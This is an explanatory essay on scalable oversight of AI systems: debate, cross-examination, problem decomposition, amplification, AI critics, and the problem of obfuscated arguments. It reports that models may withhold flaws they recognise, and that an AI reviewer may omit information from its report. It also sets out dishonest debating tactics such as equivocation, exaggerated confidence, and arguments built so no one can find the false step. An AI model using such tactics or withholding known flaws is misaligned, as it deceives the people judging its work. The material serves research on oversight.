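A hint such as "look at line 412" saves a reviewer a lot of time only if she can judge what is on that line. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. If the judge doesn't know what most of the words in these statements mean, knowing the exact location doesn't bring her closer to a verdict, and she would need someone to break the dispute down further.

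Some flaws, such as a missing check in code, have no single location for a hint to point to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI systems. One scientist thought an AI reviewer was probably right that a paper's code lacked a certain check, but hadn't read all of the code and so couldn't rule out that the check was somewhere else. A better hint would have been an input on which the missing check changes the result. McAleese and colleagues add that complex bugs can be spread across many lines, but they didn't investigate whether their critic could explain them.

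When every step of an answer is simple and written down, though, a hint that names one location can be enough. This is the idea behind *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out all the steps and the other names a single step for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how much work this takes for the judge when the problem takes the form of a circuit. Each gate in the circuit turns two bits (ones or zeros) into one bit, and the last gate gives the answer.

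Suppose Alice claims that the answer is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the last gate, he can name that gate, because it contradicts her claim. The judge reads the value and two inputs of the gate Bob named and checks that one step.

A circuit with three gates shows why Alice can't hide a lie. Gate 1 gives 1 if inputs a and b are both 1, gate 2 gives 1 if c and d are both 1, and gate 3 gives 1 if gate 1 or gate 2 does. Let a, c and d be 1 and b be 0. The gates should then read 0, 1, 1, so Alice is lying when she claims the answer is 0. If she writes 0, 1, 0, the error is at gate 3. If she writes 0, 0, 0 instead, gate 3 is consistent with gates 1 and 2, but the error moves back to gate 2, which the judge can check against the values of c and d in the question.

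Alice has written down a value for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, and Bob needs 20 bits to name one gate. The judge reads those 20 bits, one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, for a total of 23, and ignores the rest of Alice's values. In general, she reads at most log₂(n) + 3 bits, where n is the number of gates.

She can't get by with much less. Suppose the answer depends on every one of a million input bits. If the judge reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2¹⁹, or 524,288, places she might ever look. She could never read the remaining input bits, any of which might decide the answer, so she needs to read at least 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that choosing at random where to look saves her only about three bits, even if she is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

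These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, follows a fixed procedure, knows the circuit and can consult the original input. Alice wins with a false answer if Bob misses the error, and a judge who misreads the one gate she is shown has no other evidence with which to correct herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judges could read as little in debates between real language models, and whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power.

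Cross-examination also requires the problem to be reduced to exact steps. Each gate in a circuit has a known rule, so anybody can check whether its output follows from its inputs. But two careful judges could disagree about a step in a safety argument such as "the operators will notice the alarm". Cross-examination is therefore a good model for reviewing calculations and formal proofs. For looser arguments, it mostly shows how much work the judge would save if every step were as clear.

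### When the critic finds nothing

A confirmed flaw refutes an answer no matter who found it. But when a critic or a debate opponent finds no flaw, that supports the answer only to the extent that whoever was looking had the ability and incentive to find one.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much AI reviewers' ability to find bugs can vary. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. In the first set, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule for centuries wrong, and Claude found all five in every run. Later bugs broke specialist conventions that appeared in neither the code nor the instructions. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these, depending on the convention and the model family. Five functions are too few to estimate a general rate. But the reviewers that caught none missed the bugs because the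 code looked reasonable to a reader who didn't know the convention. When a critic reports no bugs, the judge should therefore find out what the critic knew about the task, and give it the specification if it had none.

Incentives are harder to assess. An AI reviewer outside a debate may gain nothing by exposing a flaw, and it may leave information it has out of its report. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared how well OpenAI's models could recognize a flawed answer with how well they could state the flaw. It found no clear sign that the models' ability to state flaws was catching up with their ability to recognize them as models improved, and concluded that even large models may have knowledge of problems that they don't put into words.

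The judge can ask the critic separately whether the answer contains a flaw and what the flaw is. If the critic rates an answer as probably flawed but can't name a flaw, the judge has a reason to keep looking. She should also read the critic's comments, not just the verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 163 reviews named a specific concern about how the program worked but still passed the change.

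### What critiques did for human reviewers

Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing suggests that people can confirm flaws they would never have found. Saunders and colleagues, who were among the first to measure this, paid people to read summaries of particular aspects of a text and list everything wrong with them. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the objection was that the setting was a video game. A reader could confirm this by noticing the word "Minecraft" in the story.

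Reviewers who saw eight critiques written by a language model reported about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone, in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

Longer lists of reported flaws might just contain more false ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be real, and 71% of those reported with them. The number of real flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Given these rates, the number of false ones would have risen from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

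So each complaint was about as trustworthy as before, but there were more false ones. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, although they were told to take enough time to find every flaw in nine cases out of ten.

Two years later, CriticGPT was a stronger critic of harder material. To train it, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug, and then rank critiques of the altered code. Programmers from the same pool also wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent around fifty minutes on a program, and could run the code. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library. On mistakes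 ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial ones much more often than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues could make it write longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones, and they didn't know which balance was best. When human reviewers received CriticGPT's comments as a draft, they often deleted some. The edited reviews covered about as much as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer imaginary bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

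In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic claimed to have found a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison slightly favors the critique, because the critic also chose which answers were reviewed again. Part of the difference may come from that choice rather than from showing the reviewer what was wrong.

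Other critics have helped less. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that programmers who started from an automatically written review reported more issues than programmers working alone, but didn't find more of the issues that had been planted in the code. One issue listed in an automatic review was only a remark that a method provided an interesting feature. Reviewers also don't reliably catch a critic's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

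The form of the help may matter as much as the critic's skill. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people rate whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. On 280 sentences for which their AI fact-checker had low confidence, raters were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% of the time with the fact-checker's search results and quotations. When the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were added, raters did not do significantly better than they did unaided, because they did much better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong.

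When the fact-checker was right, quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did no measurable harm. In a later round, when the raters were more practised, quotations no longer made a difference. Judges who are already good at finding evidence presumably gain less from being given it.

In the newest comparable study, Worledge and colleagues tested a court assistant that gives both quotations and recommendations. They trained 66 law students to review debt cases and randomly gave some the assistant. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had at most ten minutes per case to judge seven legal requirements. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and students took 25.9% less time.

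False alarms became rarer with the assistant, but CriticGPT had made them more common. Students who rejected a case over the date of the last payment were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it. A likely reason is that the assistant also quoted the passages that satisfied a requirement, whereas a critic that only lists faults can't show a reviewer that a requirement has been met.

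The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. Few of the cases had real defects, so the figures for how many defects the students caught are uncertain. The students were also new to this work and had more time than the court's staff, who spend about four minutes per case.

The help was most valuable when a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. Errors about whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, which is more a matter of comparing than searching, fell by only 5%.

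## Splitting a problem into parts the judge can check

Cross-examination works only if one debater can write out every step. Someone who counted the primes below 2⁶⁴ by testing each number would have to list more than eighteen quintillion results. A *decomposition* breaks a claim into sub-claims whose truth or falsity settles it. If the debaters disagree about one sub-claim, they can break it down too, without breaking down the others.

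### Finding a false count of primes

Irving and colleagues explain this with a debate about counting primes, and a small example works too. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. The judge will add small numbers and test a single number at the end, but she won't count the primes herself.

Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice must split that half the same way.

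| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob picks | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 | 0 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime in 1–8 instead, but then Bob would have picked that half, and she would have ended up with a false claim about some other number. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked, because the debate would have ended with a true claim about one number.

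Each round halves the range, so a range of N numbers takes log₂(N) rounds, rounded up. That is 4 rounds for 16 numbers, 20 for a million and 64 for the numbers up to 2⁶⁴. The judge does one small sum in each round and tests one number at the end. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs billions of steps for 2⁶⁴, because its steps grow roughly with the square root of the range.

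The debaters still have to do that work, because Bob can't tell which half is false unless he knows the true counts. If he picks a true half by mistake, Alice no longer has anything false to defend. Suppose only one half is false in each round and Bob picks it 95% of the time. Over 20 rounds, he would reach the false claim only about 36% of the time.

### Can every part be true and the whole false?

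The prime-counting split works because it meets three conditions that any split must meet. First, correct answers to the parts must guarantee a correct answer to the whole. If both halves have the right count, the total must be right, so a wrong total always leaves Bob a wrong half to pick. Second, the judge must be able to check each part in isolation, as she can test 15 without knowing anything about the other numbers. Third, someone must check the split itself. Here the judge can see that the two halves cover the whole range and don't overlap.

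It's easy to split a claim into parts that don't settle whether it's true. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails on one day in a thousand. An AI system concludes that both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. Both failure rates may be correct, but if the generators share a fuel tank, the conclusion is badly wrong. The split left out the sub-claim that the generators fail independently. A reviewer can look for gaps like this by trying to describe a case in which every part is true but the whole is false.

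Irving and colleagues found a subtler failure in their own method. Halving can also be used to check a long simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if each step has one correct result. Suppose the simulation covers a hundred years of weather at a sea wall, with a 10% chance of a severe storm each year, and Alice presents a century with no severe storms. Bob can't point to a false step because any single calm year is plausible, yet the chance of a century this calm is only about 1 in 38,000. He could point out that a typical century has about ten severe storms, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a revealing statistic always exists, and they leave the problem open.

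When a judgment weighs several kinds of evidence, one debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but it is unclear whether it gives the right result in other cases.

Checking each part in isolation can also be hard for the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory she can still judge the debate, as a novice can judge a game of Go, but they suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way.

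### Who makes the split and who answers the parts

In the prime-counting debate, the rules specify where to split the problem, but for most problems somebody has to think of the parts. Different people or systems do this in debate and in the two main methods related to it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a question into parts. Beth Barnes applied it to the holiday question in her interview with Filan. The person might ask which climates they like, what flights cost and whether their passport is ready. They give each question to a separate copy of the AI system, read the answers and decide where to go. The AI system then learns to give the person's answer on its own.

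At the start of training the copies answer at random, so she can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once the AI system has learned to answer those, she can use its copies to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer too. A second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, so she doesn't have to do it millions of times.

Christiano and colleagues tried splitting problems into parts on five small computing tasks. In one, the AI system had to say where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, and then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The AI system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting steps, whereas ordinary training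 needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written for each task did the splitting, so these experiments don't show whether people can split real problems well.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a real problem, comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A person could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what risks each has, and then split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. They stress that the answers only need to help somewhat, because the AI system can learn from any answer better than its own. That standard is too low for a reviewer who has to approve or reject a design. A list of costs that leaves out land purchases might improve her guess, but it could also make her choose the wrong design.

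*Recursive reward modelling* splits the evaluation into parts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model, which learns to predict a user's judgments and rewards an AI agent accordingly. When a task is too complex for the user to evaluate alone, agents she has already trained help her evaluate the agent performing it. For example, an agent that estimates building costs could help her judge an agent that designs bridges. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each later level relies on feedback from the level below. An unnoticed mistake in an early agent can therefore affect every later one.

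Leike and colleagues rely on the principle that many tasks are easier to check than to do. They accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. They expect the principle to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, such as the factors of 8,051 to support the claim that it is composite.

| Method | Who makes the split | Who answers the parts |
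|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person, or a model that imitates her | Independent copies of the AI system |
| Recursive reward modelling | People, when they decide what help an evaluation needs | Agents trained earlier |
| Debate | The debaters, within the rules | The debaters, who each have an answer to defend |

The copies in amplification have no reason to defend a particular answer to the main question. But they answer only what the person asks, and she may not think of the question that would expose a mistake. A debater has an incentive to find that question. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, though they add that amplification could have it too if developers trained the question-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

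Debate can also need fewer layers than amplification. Finding the best of 1,024 destinations by comparing them in pairs takes ten layers of amplification, because each layer halves the number left. A debate needs only two moves, as in the holiday example. Barnes also gave a practical reason for studying debate. Researchers need 30 people to act out a tree of 30 questions in which nobody sees the whole problem, but a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

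### Summarising novels that the judges hadn't read

OpenAI tried splitting on a task with no single right answer, summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to do this. A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarised each passage. The program then joined about a dozen of these summaries for the model to summarise, and the process repeated until there was one summary of the book.

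To train the model, people compared and rewrote summaries at every level, judging each one only against the text the model had been given. At the higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that training data from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it out of seven. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and more than 15% scored five. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because mistakes from each level accumulated.

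Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A judge with the same passage could easily approve this. The judge one level up would see only that summary, and would correctly find that a higher-level summary mentioning a proposal was faithful to it, so the mistake could pass every check.

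A chapter summary of a mystery novel may omit a clue that looks trivial until the last chapter. It may also omit the details that together show a character's growing resentment, because each is too small to include. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to split a text instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubt this would solve cases like the resentment.

The tree did make mistakes easier to trace, because a reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could follow it down through the levels to the original passage. A reviewer should ask for a way to do this whenever an AI system summarises a large body of evidence, and should also read the text around the passage.

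GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the text had to be split for the model as well as for the judges. Many later models can take in a whole novel, but a judge who hasn't read it still needs help. Later work has split finished claims instead of source texts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes FActScore, a 2023 method that breaks a generated text into single facts and checks each one against a reference source. Another method, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, turns an informal proof into smaller formal goals for a proof assistant to check. Neither method determines how many successful checks are enough to accept a claim.

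### Judges who saw one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step, a method it called *factored evaluation*.

In Ought's experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. She supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges then saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was, assuming all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that was. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges thought every step was likely valid.

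The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step. Judges who saw only the claim, without evidence, did no better than chance. With the best settings, factored evaluation accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%.

However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and the settings gave nearly all the weight to the most sceptical judge of each step. With a more ordinary rule, which took the judges' 25th-percentile estimate and required it to exceed 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The verdict depended so much on the rule because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely about it.

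Ought then looked at nine false claims that had passed. In eight, the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim lacked evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. Both seem to support the claim, but he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political message. The judges of this step saw the main claim next to its sub-claims and still missed the gap. The critic couldn't point it out because the rules allowed her to answer only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

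In another case, the claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which he meant that they were immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear (one character is a college graduate), but the critic couldn't fit them into a short quotation.

Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections and using simpler steps, but it hadn't tested either change. The China example is a good argument for letting critics explain. A reviewer who splits up an argument should have somebody look for missing parts and describe any gap in their own words. The drawback of simpler steps is that there are more of them, and every one has to pass. If judges approve each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes about 66% of the time, and one with ten steps only about 35%.

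### Looking for one conflict in a schedule

Zhang and colleagues study this cost mathematically. In their main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser turns this claim into a list of requirements. Each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are available, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. She writes the list before questioning the AI system, so its answers can't influence what she checks.

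The judge should also check that the list of requirements covers everything she cares about. Zhang and colleagues allow back-to-back sessions, for example, so a schedule could meet every requirement and still have a speaker finish a talk at 10:30 and be due across town at the same time.

Suppose somebody tells the judge that a schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and speaking on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. She can compare the two entries with the records and reject the schedule after one check. If nobody points her to a conflict, Zhang and colleagues have her draw requirements at random so that the AI system can't steer her away from one.

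An example with numbers that aren't from the paper shows how much a pointer helps. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each random draw has a 98% chance of missing it. If the judge may draw the same requirement more than once, she needs 149 draws for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. That is almost three times the length of the list. If she crossed off each requirement after checking it, she would still need to check 48 of the 50 for the same chance.

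Random checks work much better when faults are common. If the schedule broke ten of the 50 requirements, 14 draws would be enough. Random checks are therefore best suited to a *stable decomposition*, one whose conclusion still holds when a few parts contain small errors. The claim that a schedule has no conflicts is the opposite case, since a single conflict makes it false.

So far the organiser has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she carries out each of the 149 checks correctly 99% of the time, and rejects the schedule whenever she makes a mistake. She is now very likely to catch a bad schedule, but she will also reject a good one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁹).

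The judge can avoid some of these false rejections by repeating any failed check before she rejects the schedule, since she knows exactly which requirement failed. If her second attempt is independent of the first, a sound schedule ends up passing all 149 checks more than 98% of the time, and she is only slightly more likely to miss a real conflict. Repeating a check won't help if the records confused her, since she may well misread them again.

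### How long a review should be

Zhang and colleagues ask the reviewer to set in advance the highest chances she will tolerate of accepting a false claim (δ) and of rejecting a true one (γ).

Let c be the chance that she carries out a check correctly, and q the chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake. Its chance of passing one check is then 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n checks is at most

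[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ, which must be no more than δ.

A true claim is certain to pass only if she gets every check right, so its chance of passing is at least

cⁿ, which must be no less than 1 − γ.

(The full version also allows for an honest AI system that sometimes fails to supply the records she asks for, which lowers the chance of accepting a true claim further.)

Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. So δ determines the minimum number of checks, and γ the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, a correctly executed check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer executes 98.5% of checks correctly at first and slightly fewer as she tires. If she tolerates a 10% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one, any number of checks from 2 to 11 is acceptable.

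For the schedule with 50 requirements, no number of checks meets both of the organiser's limits on error. If she draws requirements at random and doesn't repeat failed checks, she needs at least 150 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% or less, one more than before because she sometimes makes mistakes. But she can do at most 22 if she wants to keep the chance of rejecting a good schedule to 20% or less.

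In the paper's example, a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser gets 90% of her checks right. She would need 332 successful random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If she checked at random in only a fifth of the rounds and spent the rest following up suspicious items, she would need 1,663 rounds. The follow-ups may well be more useful in practice, but the formula can't include them because nobody knows how likely they are to expose a conflict. In either case, she would do better to check all 100 requirements once, or to have a program sort the sessions by speaker and room so that overlaps are easy to see.

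### When small checks beat one large check

A small check is easier to do correctly, but the reviewer has to do several and can spend only part of her time on each. Zhang and colleagues show that small checks work better than one large check if each is easy enough to make up for the greater number of checks and the shorter time for each.

They illustrate this with matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Suppose an AI system multiplies two 20-by-20 grids and the reviewer wants to check its answer. She could work out all 400 numbers again. Or she could toss a coin for each column of the answer, add up the columns that come up heads, and compare the result with the same sum calculated directly from the original grids. This is Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. If a number in the answer is wrong, then however the other coins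 land, the sums can match when that number's column is included or when it is left out, but not both. Each check therefore catches a wrong answer at least half the time.

Zhang and colleagues give both methods the same total effort and the same calculating tool. They set the targets at a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one.

| Method | Accepts a wrong answer, at most | Accepts a right answer, at least | Meets both targets? |
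|---|---|---|---|
| One full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

A reviewer who recalculated everything perfectly would catch any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume she gets it right only 93.8% of the time. Five random checks is the right number here, because four would lead to accepting too many wrong answers and six to rejecting too many right ones.

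The result depends heavily on how hard each job is for the judge. If the full recalculation were half as demanding, it would meet both targets by itself. It would accept at least 96.6% of right answers, a better guarantee than the five random checks give, and at most 3.4% of wrong ones, which is almost as good. Zhang and colleagues chose the difficulty figures as illustrations rather than measuring them. To use the method, a reviewer would have to time people on both kinds of check and count their mistakes.

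The paper's experiments used AI models and no people. One model defended an answer, and another questioned it, then accepted or rejected the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 94% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. When Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence and knew that its questioner was a smaller model, Haiku rejected 91%.

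Haiku did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, where Sonnet gave its own answers. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers unchanged and 74% of the right ones. None of these models chose its checks at random or followed the paper's rule for when to accept, so the results don't test the formulas.

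## Recognising arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range has the false count. But a debater can also split a false claim so that neither side knows which part is false. The result is an *obfuscated argument*, one that both debaters know or suspect is wrong although neither can find the flaw. The judge has to choose between a debater who has answered every specific objection and one who can only say that something must be wrong somewhere.

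### Physics debates at OpenAI

Irving and others had raised the general worry earlier, but debates between people later showed how easily such arguments arise. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI had people who knew physics debate short, tricky questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed. The judges knew little physics. In *Writeup*, the researchers set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

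The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable either. So the researchers began looking for dishonest ways to win under their own rules, and changed the rules to block each one they found. To get attentive judges who still found the physics hard, they also required later judges to get five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

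Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the problems and the changes, including these:

| What the dishonest debater did | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round consists of listed claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
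| Used a phrase in two senses | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate |
| Kept returning to the same point | Choosing the next point costs a debater part of their score |
| Exaggerated a probability | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" in two senses. The debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it includes the air, the displacement stays the same. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater chose the meaning that made that step true.

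A copy of the debater from before the attack has no information about which meaning will be convenient, so it has to commit to one. Barnes and Christiano call this cross-examination too, although it doesn't require writing out every step. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters went back and replayed part of the debate when an answer surprised the opponent.

The scoring rule deals with a different trick, exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate turns out closer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the new scoring, the dishonest debater loses so many points the other 2% of the time that exaggerating no longer helps.

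These rules mostly force a debater to commit to details, which helps only if the opponent can tell which detail is false. Barnes couldn't when she argued both sides of a question about how far two pipes squirt water. She was sure that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle (the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster) that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. She was fairly sure this argument had a flaw, but she couldn't find it. A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to spare the judge.

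By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every step. We can't tell from these examples how often the trick would work. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that she and her colleagues hadn't tested this systematically.

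### One false step among a thousand

A debater can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, without knowing where it fails. The debater picks a related claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defend both points in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a claim that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater argues:

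1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, step 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, step 1 is false, but step 2 counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So exactly one step is false, and nobody can tell which without settling A. Barnes and Christiano show how to split both steps again, using other unsettled claims, so that exactly one of the four new steps is false. After ten rounds of splitting, including the first, there are 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

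They also give an example about factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made to be hard to factor. A fast test shows that it is composite without finding any factors. The dishonest debater says it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false. But an opponent who could always tell which one to attack could factor the number by narrowing the range until only a factor was left.

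Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that a proof about the fast test is much easier to check than a claim about every possible factor, so it means more when nobody finds a mistake in the proof.

The physics arguments are harder to dismiss, because honest arguments about the same questions look much like them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments, which had about thirty steps with less than half the argument expanded. The debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points on any final step, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. A rule against long arguments that depend on every step would therefore have excluded honest arguments too.

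### "My opponent would have found the flaw"

The dishonest debater can tell the judge that the opponent would have pointed out any flaw in the argument. An honest debater with a long, correct argument would say the same. The opponent's silence is evidence that the argument is sound only if the opponent was able to find a flaw, and here even the debater who built the argument can't find one.

Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If she checks a step at random and it is correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.03%. If the opponent would find the false step in a flawed argument only 5% of the time, its failure to point one out raises the chance to just 51%.

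So the judge needs to know how good the opponent is at finding flaws in arguments of this kind. A reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about that ability. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to defend in a debate. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to explain why.

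### Knowledge that comes from patterns

This is an instance of a second limit on debate. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that debate is at best extremely inefficient at drawing out knowledge that comes from seeing many examples rather than from reasoning step by step. If a debater says "This rule of thumb worked on all the data I trained on", the judge can't confirm it without going through the data. A hint about a faulty step wouldn't help, because the claim doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning.

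Barnes and colleagues wanted to use a question about how a slinky, the coiled spring toy, behaves in a particular situation. Videos show what happens, but none of the debaters or researchers could find a convincing explanation. The researchers dropped the question because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater knows that something happens but not why.

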